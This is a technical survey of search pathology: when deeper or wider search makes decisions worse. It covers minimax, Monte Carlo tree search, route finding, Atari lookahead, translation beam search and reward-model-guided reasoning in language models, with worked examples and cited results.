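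For very small noise, the two effects cancel exactly in the two-move tree. Each level of minimax packs the true values 1.24 times as densely around the boundary, so the scorer misjudges 19% fewer positions one level further down, just enough to break even. With larger noise, the scores of sibling positions can also correct one another. In *Zakaj preiskovati globlje?* ("Why search deeper?"), Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2007) consider this the reason that deeper search helps.

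### How a maximum can reduce error

Suppose two sibling positions have true values of 0 and 1, and each is scored with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. Max will choose between them, so the parent's true value is 1. If the better sibling's score is much too low, the other's may be higher and bring the maximum closer to 1. If the better sibling's score is too high, the other's seldom changes the maximum. The maximum has a standard deviation of 0.87 and a root-mean-square error of 0.89, compared with an error of 1 for a single position's score.

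This also improves decisions. If the true values behind two scores differ by 1, comparing the scores gives the wrong order 24% of the time. If each score is instead the maximum of such a pair of siblings, and the true values still differ by 1, the error rate falls to about 21%.

The benefit depends on the gap between the siblings. If two siblings have the same true value, taking the maximum leaves the root-mean-square error at 1. With ten equally good siblings, the error rises to 1.65, because the highest score is on average 1.54 too high. Luštrek's 2004 argument covers two moves per position and a constant gap between siblings, and Luštrek acknowledges that it is less general than one might wish.

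The upward bias, a form of selection bias, can make a search look pathological even when its decisions are improving. Sadikov and colleagues found this in the chess endgame of king and rook against a lone king, for which a complete table gives the exact number of moves to checkmate from every position. They added normally distributed noise to the table's values, with a standard deviation of between 0.25 and 20 moves, and ran minimax to a depth of up to 32 half-moves.

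Deeper search seemed at first to achieve little, because the root-mean-square error of the backed-up values fell only slightly, stayed level or rose. Most of that error was an optimistic bias shared across positions. White makes the last choice in each search and picks the reply with the shortest apparent route to checkmate, so noise makes the routes look too short. Black's choices higher in the tree do not undo this, because nearly all the values Black can choose from are already too low.

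After the researchers subtracted the average bias, the remaining error fell sharply with depth for noise below about three moves. They also played out all 25,233 undecided positions against a perfect defender. With noise below about three moves, deeper search brought White's play closer to the optimum until the improvement levelled off. Noise of a quarter of a move was an exception because it hardly affected play even without search. With noise of five moves or more, White could not deliver checkmate within the required 50 moves.

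Sadikov and colleagues argue that related positions and frequent chances to blunder cannot explain why minimax works, because this endgame has both and the backed-up values still did not improve. Their result shows that these properties do not guarantee more accurate values. But the decisions did improve, so the properties may still keep deeper search from making decisions worse.

### Many moves and coarse scores

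Repeatedly taking maxima and minima causes a different problem when a scorer can return only a few values. Each level removes some of the highest and lowest values, until perhaps only two remain. The tree then behaves like the pathological models that contain only wins and losses. Luštrek (2007), in *Patologija v hevrističnih preiskovalnih algoritmih* ("Pathology in heuristic search algorithms"), shows that a larger branching factor speeds up this loss of values, while similarity between nearby positions slows it down.

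In *Pathology in Minimax Searching* (2007), Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues measured how many distinct values are needed to stop deeper search from being harmful. They simulated 10,000 trees per setting with independent positions, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to values between 0 and 1, and compared wrong decisions at depths 1 and 5. The table gives the results.

| Moves per position | Distinct values needed |
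|---|---|
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 23 |
| 7 | 39 |
| 9 | 85 |

These figures suggest that a scale fine enough for a narrow tree can be much too coarse for a wide one. They do not show how finely a scorer must distinguish positions in a particular game, because they limit the true values of positions as well as the scores.

Kaluža and colleagues then made nearby positions more similar. When they generated each value around its parent's value, some pathology remained even at the greatest similarity. When they instead sorted random values so that neighbours had similar values, the pathology disappeared from narrow trees but not from wide ones. Similarity evidently helps, but how much depends on how it is produced.

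*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010), the fullest synthesis of this research, combined simulations with experiments on real games. According to Zuckerman and colleagues' review, pathology was more common and more severe when the branching factor was high and granularity and local similarity were low. Nau and colleagues treat two earlier explanations as special cases of similarity: that some positions have much more reliable scores than others, and that different sequences of moves can lead to the same position.

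The experiments included two chess endgames for which complete tables of correct values exist. Deeper search helped overall, but between 5.5% and 9.2% of positions were pathological, meaning that looking further ahead made the decision worse. In kalah, a game in which players move seeds around a row of pits, pathology occurred consistently throughout the game once positions had enough possible moves. The researchers had modified kalah to make the experiment easier, so the finding does not apply directly to the standard game, but it does show that pathology can arise outside artificial number trees.

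### Monte Carlo tree search can fail with perfect scores

Minimax always chooses the best move if every score is correct. Monte Carlo tree search may not, because it rates a move by the average score of the positions visited beneath it. Those averages approach the minimax value only if the search increasingly concentrates on the best moves for both players. The constant c in the UCT rule controls how often the search explores moves that look worse.

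Nguyen and Ramanujan studied this in what they call critical win-loss games. Every position is won or lost, and the tree grows from the top down. All moves from a lost position lose. In a won position, one randomly chosen move wins, and each other move loses with probability γ, the critical rate defined earlier, which is fixed here for the whole game.

With γ = 1, each won position has exactly one winning move. Suppose each position has two moves and Max must choose between a winning move and a losing one. The table shows the true share of positions won for Max at each level below the two moves.

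| Levels below the move | Winning move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 65.6% |

The gap halves at each level because a line beneath either move soon contains mistakes by both players, so the result depends little on the original move. Minimax ignores these mistakes by following only the best replies, but an average over all lines includes them. In general, each level multiplies the gap by 1 − γ(1 − 1/b). With ten moves per position (b = 10) and γ = 1, each level leaves a tenth of the previous gap.

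Nguyen and Ramanujan's theorem concerns games with γ = 1. It says that UCT with a budget of N positions is pathological if

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 ln N)),

even when every score is the position's true value. So large a constant outweighs any difference in scores, and the search visits all moves equally. For N = 100 the bound is about 330, and for N = 10,000 it is about 233,000. Practical searches use much smaller constants (the earlier worked example used 1), but in the experiments pathology often appeared far below the bound.

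The two shares get closer with depth but never become exactly equal, whereas the proof treats them as equal at great depth and so treats the decision as a guess. With two moves per position, every level has exactly one more won position beneath the winning move than beneath the losing move. A search that has covered every position in the first ten levels has seen 1,023 positions under each move and found ten more wins under the winning one, so it chooses correctly if it stops there.

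Most search budgets run out partway through a level, so the decision depends on which positions the search happened to reach. When the next level is half full, chance typically changes the difference in wins by about 13, which is more than the winning move's lead of ten. Six levels later the lead is 16, but chance typically changes the difference by about 105, so the winning move comes out ahead only about 56% of the time. Every score in this calculation is correct, and the error comes from averaging over lines that good players would avoid.

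For their main experiments, Nguyen and Ramanujan drew each noisy score at random from Stockfish's evaluations of either winning or losing chess positions, depending on the true value. They generated 500 games per setting, each up to 50 levels deep, and compared decisions after 10 to 100,000 rounds of search.

With γ = 1, more search eventually led to worse decisions at every branching factor and exploration constant c tested. With γ = 0.9, the effect was clearest when both the branching factor and c were large, and with γ = 0.5 it almost disappeared. The effect still appeared at high c when the researchers replaced the noisy scores with true values.

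Ordinary minimax with the noisy scores was also pathological in these games, especially for γ of 0.7 or more. The earlier rule for small errors gives similar thresholds of 0.5 for two moves per position and 0.67 for five. The pathology occurred even though the scores took many different values, which counts against the view that fine-grained scores prevent it. Luštrek's model suggests that fine-grained scores were not enough because they came from the same two distributions at every depth, so winning positions never became clearer further ahead.

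It is unknown whether UCT behaves this way in chess. The critical rate is high in many of the sampled chess positions and low in many others, whereas the artificial games keep it fixed for dozens of moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan also tried UCT on the original board-splitting game and found little sign of pathology, although minimax can be pathological there. Those trees were at most 20 levels deep because the whole tree had to fit in memory.

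### Properties to measure

Each explanation corresponds to a property one can measure in a sample of positions with known true values. Solved endgames provide exact values, and for other positions a much deeper search can be used instead, as in the critical-rate measurements. The sample should resemble the positions in which the program has to choose, because all of these properties can vary within a game.

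| Property | What to measure | What favors deeper search |
|---|---|---|
| Spare winning moves | The number of moves times the share of won positions with exactly one winning move | A product below 1, if errors are rare and independent |
| Local similarity | The spread of true values among siblings, divided by the spread across the whole tree | A low ratio |
| Shared errors | The correlation between siblings' scoring errors, after subtracting true values | A high correlation, which mainly protects the order of moves |
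| Early decisions | The share of positions at the search limit whose result the scorer knows exactly | A share that is large and grows with depth |
| Clearer positions | The rate at which the scorer names the wrong winner, at successive depths | A fall per level of over 19% with two moves, or 49% with ten, in trees like Beal's |
| Granularity | How often the best backed-up values tie although the moves differ in true value | Few ties, with no increase at greater depth |
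| Averaging in MCTS | The share of visits that go to the best reply at each position | A share that rises towards 100% as the budget grows |
| Decision quality | How often the chosen move is correct at each depth, for each type of position | A rise in every type, whatever happens to the error of the scores |

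## Looking ahead without an opponent

A search for the answer to a sum, the best translation of a sentence or the shortest route across a map has no opponent. The searcher chooses every step, so every level of the tree takes a maximum (or, for route lengths, a minimum). Each choice favors errors that make an option look better than it is, and there are no opponent's levels to offset them, as there are in minimax.

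### One maximum over all the leaves

A maximum of maxima is simply the highest score of all. If each point has b continuations and the search looks d steps ahead, it picks the highest of b^d scores. The earlier bound on selection bias for N independent normal errors, σ√(2 ln N), then becomes

σ√(2d ln b).

The number of leaves grows exponentially with depth, but the bias grows only with the square root of depth, so looking four times as far ahead doubles the bias.

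An overestimate doesn't cause a bad choice if it is the same for every first step. The choice depends on how many good leaves lie under the right first step. Suppose there are two trees in which each point has four continuations, the scoring errors are independent with σ = 1, and a good leaf is better than a bad one by 2. In the first tree, only one leaf is good at each depth, as when only one line of reasoning leads to the answer. In the second, every leaf under the right first step is good.

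| Depth | Leaves | Average highest error | Right first step, one good leaf | Right first step, all leaves under it good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.03 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.77 | 68% | 94% |
| 3 | 64 | 2.34 | 53% | 98% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.25 | 34% | 99.8% |

The errors are the same in both trees, but deeper search makes the decision much worse in one and almost always correct in the other. In the first tree, the only good leaf gets one draw of noise while its competitors get hundreds, so accuracy falls towards the 25% expected from random guessing. In the second, the right step leads to many good leaves, so it gets many draws too. The highest of many normal errors also varies less than a single error, which makes the difference of 2 easier to detect.

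The first tree is consistent with the proof that independent normal noise never makes best-of-N worse. Best-of-N draws from a fixed population, so the share of good candidates stays the same, while each extra level of this tree divides that share by four.

Search reliably selects a single good leaf only if the leaf's advantage Δ exceeds roughly σ√(2d ln b). If Δ is constant, deeper search remains as reliable only if the noise σ falls in proportion to 1/√d. Without an opponent, the reduction needed at each further level therefore shrinks with depth, from 29% between depths 1 and 2 to 5% between depths 10 and 11. In Beal's minimax tree with two moves per position, the error rate had to fall by 19% at every level.

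Dalal and colleagues solve the same inequality for the number of candidates and call the result the largest useful pool:

1 + e^(Δ²/(2σ²)).

This is about 8 when Δ is 2σ and about 91 when it is 3σ. Their model does not imply that a larger pool does worse than a single unselected answer, though they expect it to. With one correct candidate among n, a random draw is correct with probability 1/n, and the highest-scoring candidate is correct more often whenever Δ is positive. In the table's tree with one good leaf, a search to depth 5 finds that leaf 12% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random pick. The formula is a rough guide to when wrong candidates start to win often. Explaining an actual fall below unselected answers requires errors that are not independent noise.

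### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Scoring errors in a tree are unlikely to be independent, because partial answers with the same beginning share most of their text. Suppose the errors of any two leaves have correlation ρ. Each error then consists of a part common to all leaves, with variance ρσ², and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The common part leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the private parts compete. They contribute a bias of at most

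σ√(1 − ρ)·√(2d ln b).

A correlation of 0.75 halves the noise that affects the ranking.

An error shared by a family of bad answers does not cancel out. Suppose that one leaf in 1,000 belongs to such a family, and that the shared error raises the family's scores by 2σ more than its lower quality reduces them. With four continuations per point, a search to depth 7 has 16,384 leaves, about 16 of them in the family. The highest private error outside the family is then on average 2.2σ above the highest inside it, so the family's best leaf scores slightly lower on average than the best leaf outside it. At depth 10, with about a million leaves, the difference is only 1.6σ, and the top-scoring leaf usually comes from the family. The family's rarity offers less protection as the search grows, because the highest private error rises more and more slowly as leaves are added.

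In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) make a similar distinction for searches that use a process reward model. Their analysis of extreme scores assumes independent normal noise, and they treat errors shared by solutions with similar beginnings as a separate problem. Both kinds of error can mislead a search, but drawing more candidates reduces the effect of only the independent noise.

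### Finding a route on a map

In 2003, Vadim Bulitko and colleagues found in a small synthetic tree of three levels that looking further ahead can hurt even without an opponent. Luštrek and Bulitko later examined the effect in *Thinking Too Much*, using five maps from a commercial computer game. They set 1,000 problems in which a character had to reach a goal 90 to 100 steps away. The program looked between one and ten steps ahead, estimated the remaining distance as if there were no obstacles, moved the character to the most promising point at the edge of its search, and searched again. It also learned by raising any estimate that a search showed to be too low.

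In 92.8% of the problems, looking one step further ahead made the route longer at least once. That figure overstates the effect, because going from depth 1 to depth 10 gives nine chances for an increase. Ten route lengths in random order would have 4.5 increases on average, and almost every problem would count as pathological, but the actual average was about 2.4. Luštrek describes the pathology as "common, but not very strong". When the program started from each location on the maps and did not learn, a deeper search replaced a right move with a wrong one in only 3.9% of locations.

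Luštrek names two causes. The first is learning, since a program with a short lookahead revisits the same places more often and so corrects more of its estimates there. When the researchers measured wrong moves using the original, uncorrected estimates, the share of pathological problems fell from 93.7% to 70.4%. The second is that a program looking d steps ahead also walked d steps before searching again, which gave shallow searches more chances to change course. Searching after every step reduced the share to 34.7%, or 39.8% when measured by route length.

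A third effect, unlike the first two causes, involved selection bias. The program chose the lowest estimated total distance, and its estimates were never too high because they ignored obstacles. The lowest estimates therefore tend to be the most mistaken, and a deeper search has more estimates to choose from. To test this, Luštrek and Bulitko replaced every estimate with one that was as much too high as the original was too low. The share of pathological problems fell only to about 86%, and problems with four or more increases in route length became three times as common. Yet the routes were 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter and nearly optimal, so counting increases can evidently make a much better search look worse.

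### Atari games and unfamiliar positions

A clearer case of damage from maximisation comes from Atari games. *Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021) started with trained agents that played at a superhuman level. Each agent had a value function, a neural network that estimates the future reward of every action. The paper added an exhaustive search up to four steps deep, using an exact copy of the game to simulate each sequence of actions. The search scored each sequence by summing the rewards along the way and the value function's estimate at the end, then took the first action of the best sequence.

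Although the search simulated the future exactly, scores in many of the games fell below those of the agents without search, sometimes to the level of random play. Scores fell most at depth 1. The agents had mostly taken good actions during training, so their value functions were seldom trained on the results of bad ones. In one position from Breakout, a bat-and-ball game, the agent's own estimates favored moving left to meet the ball, but a one-step search overrated the unfamiliar positions that the other actions led to and moved right. The search chose the same action as the agent in only 18% of Breakout positions and 1.96% of positions in another game, Frostbite.

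In the earlier example, all first steps had equally noisy leaves. Here, errors are larger after the alternatives than after the agent's own choice, which leads to familiar positions. Hallak and colleagues measured how much an action's estimated value changed after one step of lookahead. The change was 1.5 times as large for the alternatives in Breakout and twice as large in Frostbite. Selection bias is proportional to the noise, so it gives the alternatives an unearned advantage. In the paper's model, with A possible actions, this advantage grows roughly in proportion to √(d ln A).

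The model does not easily explain why depth 1 was worst. Hallak and colleagues point out that the search multiplies an estimate d steps ahead by γ^d, where the discount γ is below 1, so deeper estimates count for less. But with a typical discount of 0.99, the product √d·γ^d keeps rising until about depth 50. A more likely reason for the recovery at depths 2 to 4 is that a longer lookahead includes more exact rewards, though the experiment did not separate the two effects.

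Training with search avoided the problem. When the researchers trained new agents for two days with search choosing every action, depth 4 gave the highest score of the four depths in four of five games. In Asteroids, the score rose from 2,093 at depth 1 to 17,929 at depth 4. Asteroids was also an exception among the original agents, since ordinary search worked as well there as a version that corrects for the extra bias. The damage therefore came from applying a value function to positions that were rare in its training, and not from taking a maximum over many leaves in itself.

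### Translations that shrink to nothing

Machine translation systems usually score a sentence by the probability that the translation model itself gives it, so the base model is also the scorer. They use beam search one token at a time, so the experiments vary the search's width, not its depth. An advantage of these experiments is that researchers can extend the search until they find the translation with the highest score of all.

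*Neural Machine Translation* is a 2019 review by that limit's main investigator, Felix Stahlberg.

The review separates search errors, where the search misses the highest-scoring translation, from model errors, where the model gives a worse translation a higher score. A wider search reduces only search errors.

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, varied the beam size for eight language pairs. For almost every pair, quality fell beyond some beam size, ranging from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian, mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. Dividing each translation's score by its length raised most of these sizes to between 30 and 50, but quality still fell beyond them. According to *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018), many researchers had seen quality fall beyond beam sizes of 5 or 10.

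Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, then found the highest-scoring German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Every added token lowers a translation's probability, so their program could safely abandon any partial translation that was less probable than the best complete one found so far. BLEU, in the table below, measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

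| Search | BLEU | Highest-scoring translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The model assigned the highest probability to an empty translation for more than half the sentences. A translation of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, has a total probability of about 1 in 27,000, so the empty translation ranks above it if the probability of stopping immediately is higher than that. A narrow beam discards the empty translation at the first step because ten ordinary opening words are more probable. A stronger model still ranked the empty translation highest for 25.8% of sentences.

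The model scores all these short translations too high, and comparing only translations of equal length cancels that shared error. Stahlberg and Byrne tested this on the 48.3% of sentences for which the slower calculation was feasible. Unrestricted exact search scored 27.2, against 37.0 for a beam of 10. Exact search also scored 37.0 when they restricted it to translations as long as the beam's, and 37.9 when they restricted it to the length of the human translation. The large loss therefore came from comparing translations of different lengths, not from searching thoroughly.

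Copies of the source sentence form another such family. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found that copies made up 2.6% of English-to-French outputs with a beam of 1 and 3.5% with a beam of 20. The first copied word is improbable, so only a wide beam keeps it, but the words after it are highly probable once copying has begun. Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, found the same pattern in three text-generation tasks, where wider beams favored outputs with a very improbable early token and probable later ones. Forbidding such early tokens eliminated the loss of quality. If the errors were independent noise, wider beams would not favor one recognisable pattern.

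### Which lessons from game trees apply to text

The properties that help or harm minimax do not all work the same way when a language model searches for an answer.

| Property | Effect in minimax | Effect in search over text | Basis for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local similarity | Protects | Carries over, through a different mechanism | Inference |
| Lines that end early | Protect | Protect only with a reliable checker; otherwise can change sign | Inference; harm measured in translation |
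| Better scores further ahead | Protect | Carries over | Measured, but results conflict between scorers |
| High branching factor | Harms | Carries over, more weakly | Inference |
| Coarse scores | Harm | Harm the choice of a step, but can protect the choice of an answer | Inference |

Local similarity protects minimax by providing spare winning moves. Without an opponent, it helps because a good step then leads to many good endings, as in the second tree of the opening example. One could measure it in text by sampling endings from several alternative steps and comparing their success rates. *VinePPO* (2024), a paper on training language models, estimated these rates from 256 endings per step on competition mathematics. For most of its training, a learned value network was close to chance at picking the best of five next steps. The steps may have been almost equally good, so that the mistakes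 mattered little, or the network's errors may have been large, and we can't tell which from how often it picked the best step.

Early endings in a game protect minimax because their results are known. In text generation, the scorer can only estimate how good a finished answer is, unless software tests or a proof checker can verify it. The empty translation ends as early as possible, and its score was the most misleading of all. Mistakes in text are also less final than a lost position in a game, since a model can correct them in a later step.

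Whether scores become more accurate further ahead depends on the scorer. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found that a process reward model's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the correctness of the final answer near the end of a solution, and 0.37 ten steps earlier. They write that reliability "degrades with reasoning depth", but their measurements show more accurate scores near the end. If a score were correctness plus independent noise, these figures would mean about 31% less noise over ten steps. By the square-root rule for a single good leaf, that reduction would justify going from one fully branching level to two, but not adding ten.

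In *VinePPO*, by contrast, the value network's error grew as a solution progressed. *VinePPO* suggests that this happened because early steps resemble the training data while later ones are more varied. Estimates from sampled endings became more accurate towards the end, because the model's continuations became more predictable. Joo and Klabjan's assumption that noise never increases from step to step therefore fits some scorers but not others.

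Looking further ahead in text does not have to add leaves. The lookahead search described earlier extends each candidate step by a single continuation, so the number of competing scores is the same at any depth. Selection bias should therefore not grow with depth unless the later scores are noisier, and any gain in accuracy can improve the choice. This follows from the formula and has not been measured.

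The branching factor affects the bias only through its logarithm, so going from 4 continuations to 16 adds as much bias as doubling the depth. For a language model, the branching factor is the number of continuations the search scores, not the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. The Atari results fit this prediction loosely, since results worsened most in Frostbite, which had the most actions (18). But Frostbite also had the larger of the two reported differences in noise, so the number of actions may not be the reason.

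Without an opponent, coarse scores can produce ties faster than in minimax. Suppose each leaf has an independent 1% chance of the top score, and each point has four continuations. In minimax, 1% is far below the 28% threshold for four moves, so top scores disappear as values move up the tree. Taking a maximum at every level removes that threshold, and all four first steps tie at the top with a probability of 73% at depth 5 and over 99.9% at depth 6. When they tie, the scores give no guidance about which step to take. For finished answers, though, a scorer that ties a sound answer with a misleading one at least does not rank the misleading one first. Choosing at random among the top-scoring answers works like the accept-or-reject rule, whose accuracy on a single problem does not fall as the number of independent draws grows.

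## Step-by-step search in language models

Best-of-N compares only finished answers, whereas beam search prunes after every step, so a correct partial solution must survive every round. Suppose a search holds one correct partial solution, and each round keeps it with probability 0.95. It survives ten rounds 60% of the time and twenty rounds 36%. Once the search has discarded every correct partial solution, later rounds can choose only among incorrect ones, even if the reward model scores them accurately.

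Real losses are usually smaller than this because a problem often has several correct beginnings and the base model sometimes corrects an early mistake. But scoring errors have more chances to affect the output in beam search, which selects at every step, than in best-of-N, which selects only once.

### What pruning saves

Suppose a solution has 40 steps and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.8. Only about one complete answer in 7,500 is correct, so best-of-N would generate about 300,000 steps, on average, to produce one. With a perfect scorer, a search could draw four continuations at each step and keep a correct one. At least one of the four is correct 99.84% of the time, so this search would finish correctly 94% of the time after generating 160 steps.

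*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this advantage for an imperfect scorer. The paper's beam search scores a partial answer by the base model's probability for it, and uses a reward model only to choose among the finished answers. It estimates the probabilities by drawing N next tokens from each partial answer it has kept and counting how often each token appears. Here each step has its own coverage coefficient C, which is 50 if the right next token has a probability of 1 in 50.

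The paper first constructs a problem on which plain beam search loses the right answer at least half the time unless N exceeds C²/16. For C = 50 that is 156 samples, although the right token turns up about three times in 156 draws. The search fails because it overestimates the probability of the rare tokens it draws. A token with a probability of one in a million that appears once in 156 draws gets an estimated probability of 1 in 156, and enough of these inflated estimates can push the right beginning out of the beam. The construction needs a vocabulary much larger than C⁴, which is over six million for C = 50. No language model has that many tokens, but a search that adds a whole sentence at each step has at least that many possible steps.

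If the search ignores every token whose frequency falls below a threshold, the required N drops from order C² to roughly order C. The total number of samples then grows roughly as the cube of the answer's length. For best-of-N, the corresponding coefficient is the product of the C values at every step, which grows exponentially with length.

This advantage depends on the strong condition that, at every length, the right beginning is more probable under the base model than any other. Anyone who could read the model's token probabilities would then get the right answer without a search, by taking the most probable token at each step. The theorem therefore covers problems that are hard because the search has to estimate these probabilities, but not those where the model prefers a wrong step. The advantage also does not extend to the final choice. The part of the error bound that comes from the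 reward model still contains the exponentially growing product, and neither more samples nor a wider beam reduces it.

He and colleagues also tested the method on 500 multiplications of four-by-four matrices, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Plain beam search that kept two beginnings got 37.2% right, compared with 33.2% for best-of-N at a slightly smaller budget. Keeping four beginnings raised this to 48.2%, and keeping eight raised it to 53.6%. At its best setting for each number of beginnings, the frequency filter added between 1.4 and 3 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from chance on 500 problems.

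Pruning can fail even if the scores contain no estimation error. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives an example in which an opening's score is an exact average over the base model's possible continuations. With such a score, an opening with many mediocre endings can outrank one with a few excellent endings. In the example, beam search discards every good opening by the halfway point of an H-step answer unless it keeps more than 2^(H/2 − 1) openings, which is about 524,000 for a 40-step answer.

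### How accurate the scorer has to be

Two studies in 2024 examined when tree search is worth the extra computation. Snell and colleagues found that wider beams lowered accuracy on easier questions, and concluded that the best method depends on how hard the question is. Most candidate answers to an easy question are correct, so search can improve little and can replace a correct answer with a wrong one that the scorer overrates. Choosing the method and its settings by difficulty made the extra computation more than four times as efficient as best-of-N.

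*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) varied the scorer's accuracy directly. The base model, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries and short programs for school arithmetic. A simulated scorer had access to the correct result but inverted its score in a chosen share of cases. Reranking improved steadily as the scorer became more accurate. Tree search did worse than reranking when the scorer was at most 80% accurate, and overtook it at around 90%.

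How this tree search scores a partial program helps explain the threshold. It has the base model complete the program several times and takes the highest score among the completions. Suppose all the completions of a partial program are wrong and the scorer inverts one score in five. With five completions, the partial program gets a top score with probability 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If the scorer inverts one score in ten, the probability is still 41%.

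The study then used language models as scorers. The table shows the percentage of correct queries on 400 database questions from the Spider collection. The base model got 62.3% right without search, taking the most probable token each time.

| Scorer | Reranking | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 57.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.3 | 56.2 |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 61.5 | 56.0 |
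| CodeLlama-13B, with execution results | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, with execution results | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned, with execution results | 70.3 | 67.5 |
| Perfect scorer | 71.0 | 76.2 |

In the first three rows, both methods did worse than no search. The scorers improved greatly when their input included whether a query ran and what it returned. Tree search still did slightly worse than reranking, and beat it by a statistically significant margin only with the perfect scorer. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

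With the best of these scorers, reranking succeeded and tree search failed on 28 Spider questions. In 17 of these, the scorer had preferred a wrong program, and in the other 11, the search stopped before it found a correct one. This search never deletes a partial program, so it could go back, but it kept extending a high-scoring wrong program and stopped as soon as it had a complete one, which has much the same effect as pruning.

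Work on process reward models supports the same conclusion. Cinquin and colleagues found that neither beam search nor MCTS beat best-of-N on mathematics, despite using more compute. Methods that need accurate scores at every point of the tree did significantly worse than best-of-N. Among the tree searches, a version of MCTS that used only the scores of finished solutions had the best average rank.

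### Falling behind repeated sampling

Yu and colleagues give the most detailed account of where pruning goes wrong. In their comparison, beam search starts ahead of repeated sampling and ends behind it. They used two kinds of scorer, a process reward model and a value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will reach the right answer. The table shows beam search's coverage on MATH minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, with DeepSeekMath 7B as the base model and 1 or 32 finished solutions per problem.

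| Problems | Value model, 1 | Value model, 32 | Process reward model, 1 | Process reward model, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, absent from training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
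| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

These losses are relative, and coverage increases with variety, which pruning removes. Many of the 32 survivors may descend from the same early step, so a mistake in that step would spoil all of the ones that share it, whereas repeated sampling makes 32 independent attempts.

With 32 solutions, the process reward model did worse than the value model on every level. Yu and colleagues suspect the cause is its training data, the automatically labelled steps from *Math-Shepherd*, which they found noisy and in places incomplete.

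To find out why searches failed, the researchers examined runs that used the value model and kept 8 of 64 candidate paths. At each step, they checked whether any candidate could still lead to the right answer. Depending on the base model and the problems, 77% to 89% of failed searches had generated at least one viable path and then discarded all the viable ones. The other failed searches had not generated one.

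The definition of "viable" probably inflates the first group. On MATH, a path counted as viable if at least one of 16 sampled completions reached the right answer. A path with only a 5% chance of success passes that test 56% of the time, and discarding it is not clearly a mistake. Failures were also concentrated at steps with few viable candidates, where these marginal paths matter most.

To see why a larger pool of candidates can lower coverage, the researchers drew up to 256 first steps and measured how often at least one viable step survived the first round of pruning. As the pool grew, more problems had a viable first step in it, but the share in which one survived rose only slightly, levelled off or, in some settings, declined. In those settings, the extra candidates made the scorer discard viable steps it would have kept from a smaller pool.

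### What the limit on beam width measures

Dalal and colleagues propose a largest useful pool of 1 + e^(Δ²/(2σ²)) candidates, where Δ is the quality advantage of the single correct candidate and σ is the scoring noise. At this size, selection bias among the wrong candidates cancels the correct one's advantage. In their experiments, a beam of 4 has a pool of 16, which equals the limit when Δ is 2.33σ.

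At that limit, the search still works well. With Δ = 2.33σ and 16 candidates, the correct one scores highest about 70% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. A beam of 4 loses the correct candidate only if at least four wrong ones outscore it. The correct candidate therefore survives one round of pruning about 94% of the time, compared with 25% if the four were chosen at random.

Over ten rounds of pruning, each with one correct candidate among 16, the chance of keeping the correct candidate every time falls to about 52%. That is unreliable but far better than pruning at random.

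The experiments tested three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. They used two scorers, the base model's confidence in its own text and a process reward model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each beam width.

| Base model and scorer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, confidence | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
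| Llama-3.1-8B, confidence | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B, confidence | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, process reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, process reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B, process reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

The largest fall is 5.4 points and the largest gain is 8.9. If we treat the two ends of each row as independent, the falls are only about 1.5 standard errors for Llama and 1.2 for Mistral. The contrast between the scorers is more convincing than either fall, because all three base models did better at width 4 with the process reward model as the scorer than with confidence.

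Dalal and colleagues read these results as confirming the formula, with a limit of 1 beam for confidence and at least 4 for the process reward model. But they did not measure Δ or σ for either scorer, and they inferred the limits from the same accuracy figures that the limits are meant to explain. The experiment therefore shows that the scorer matters, but it does not test the formula.

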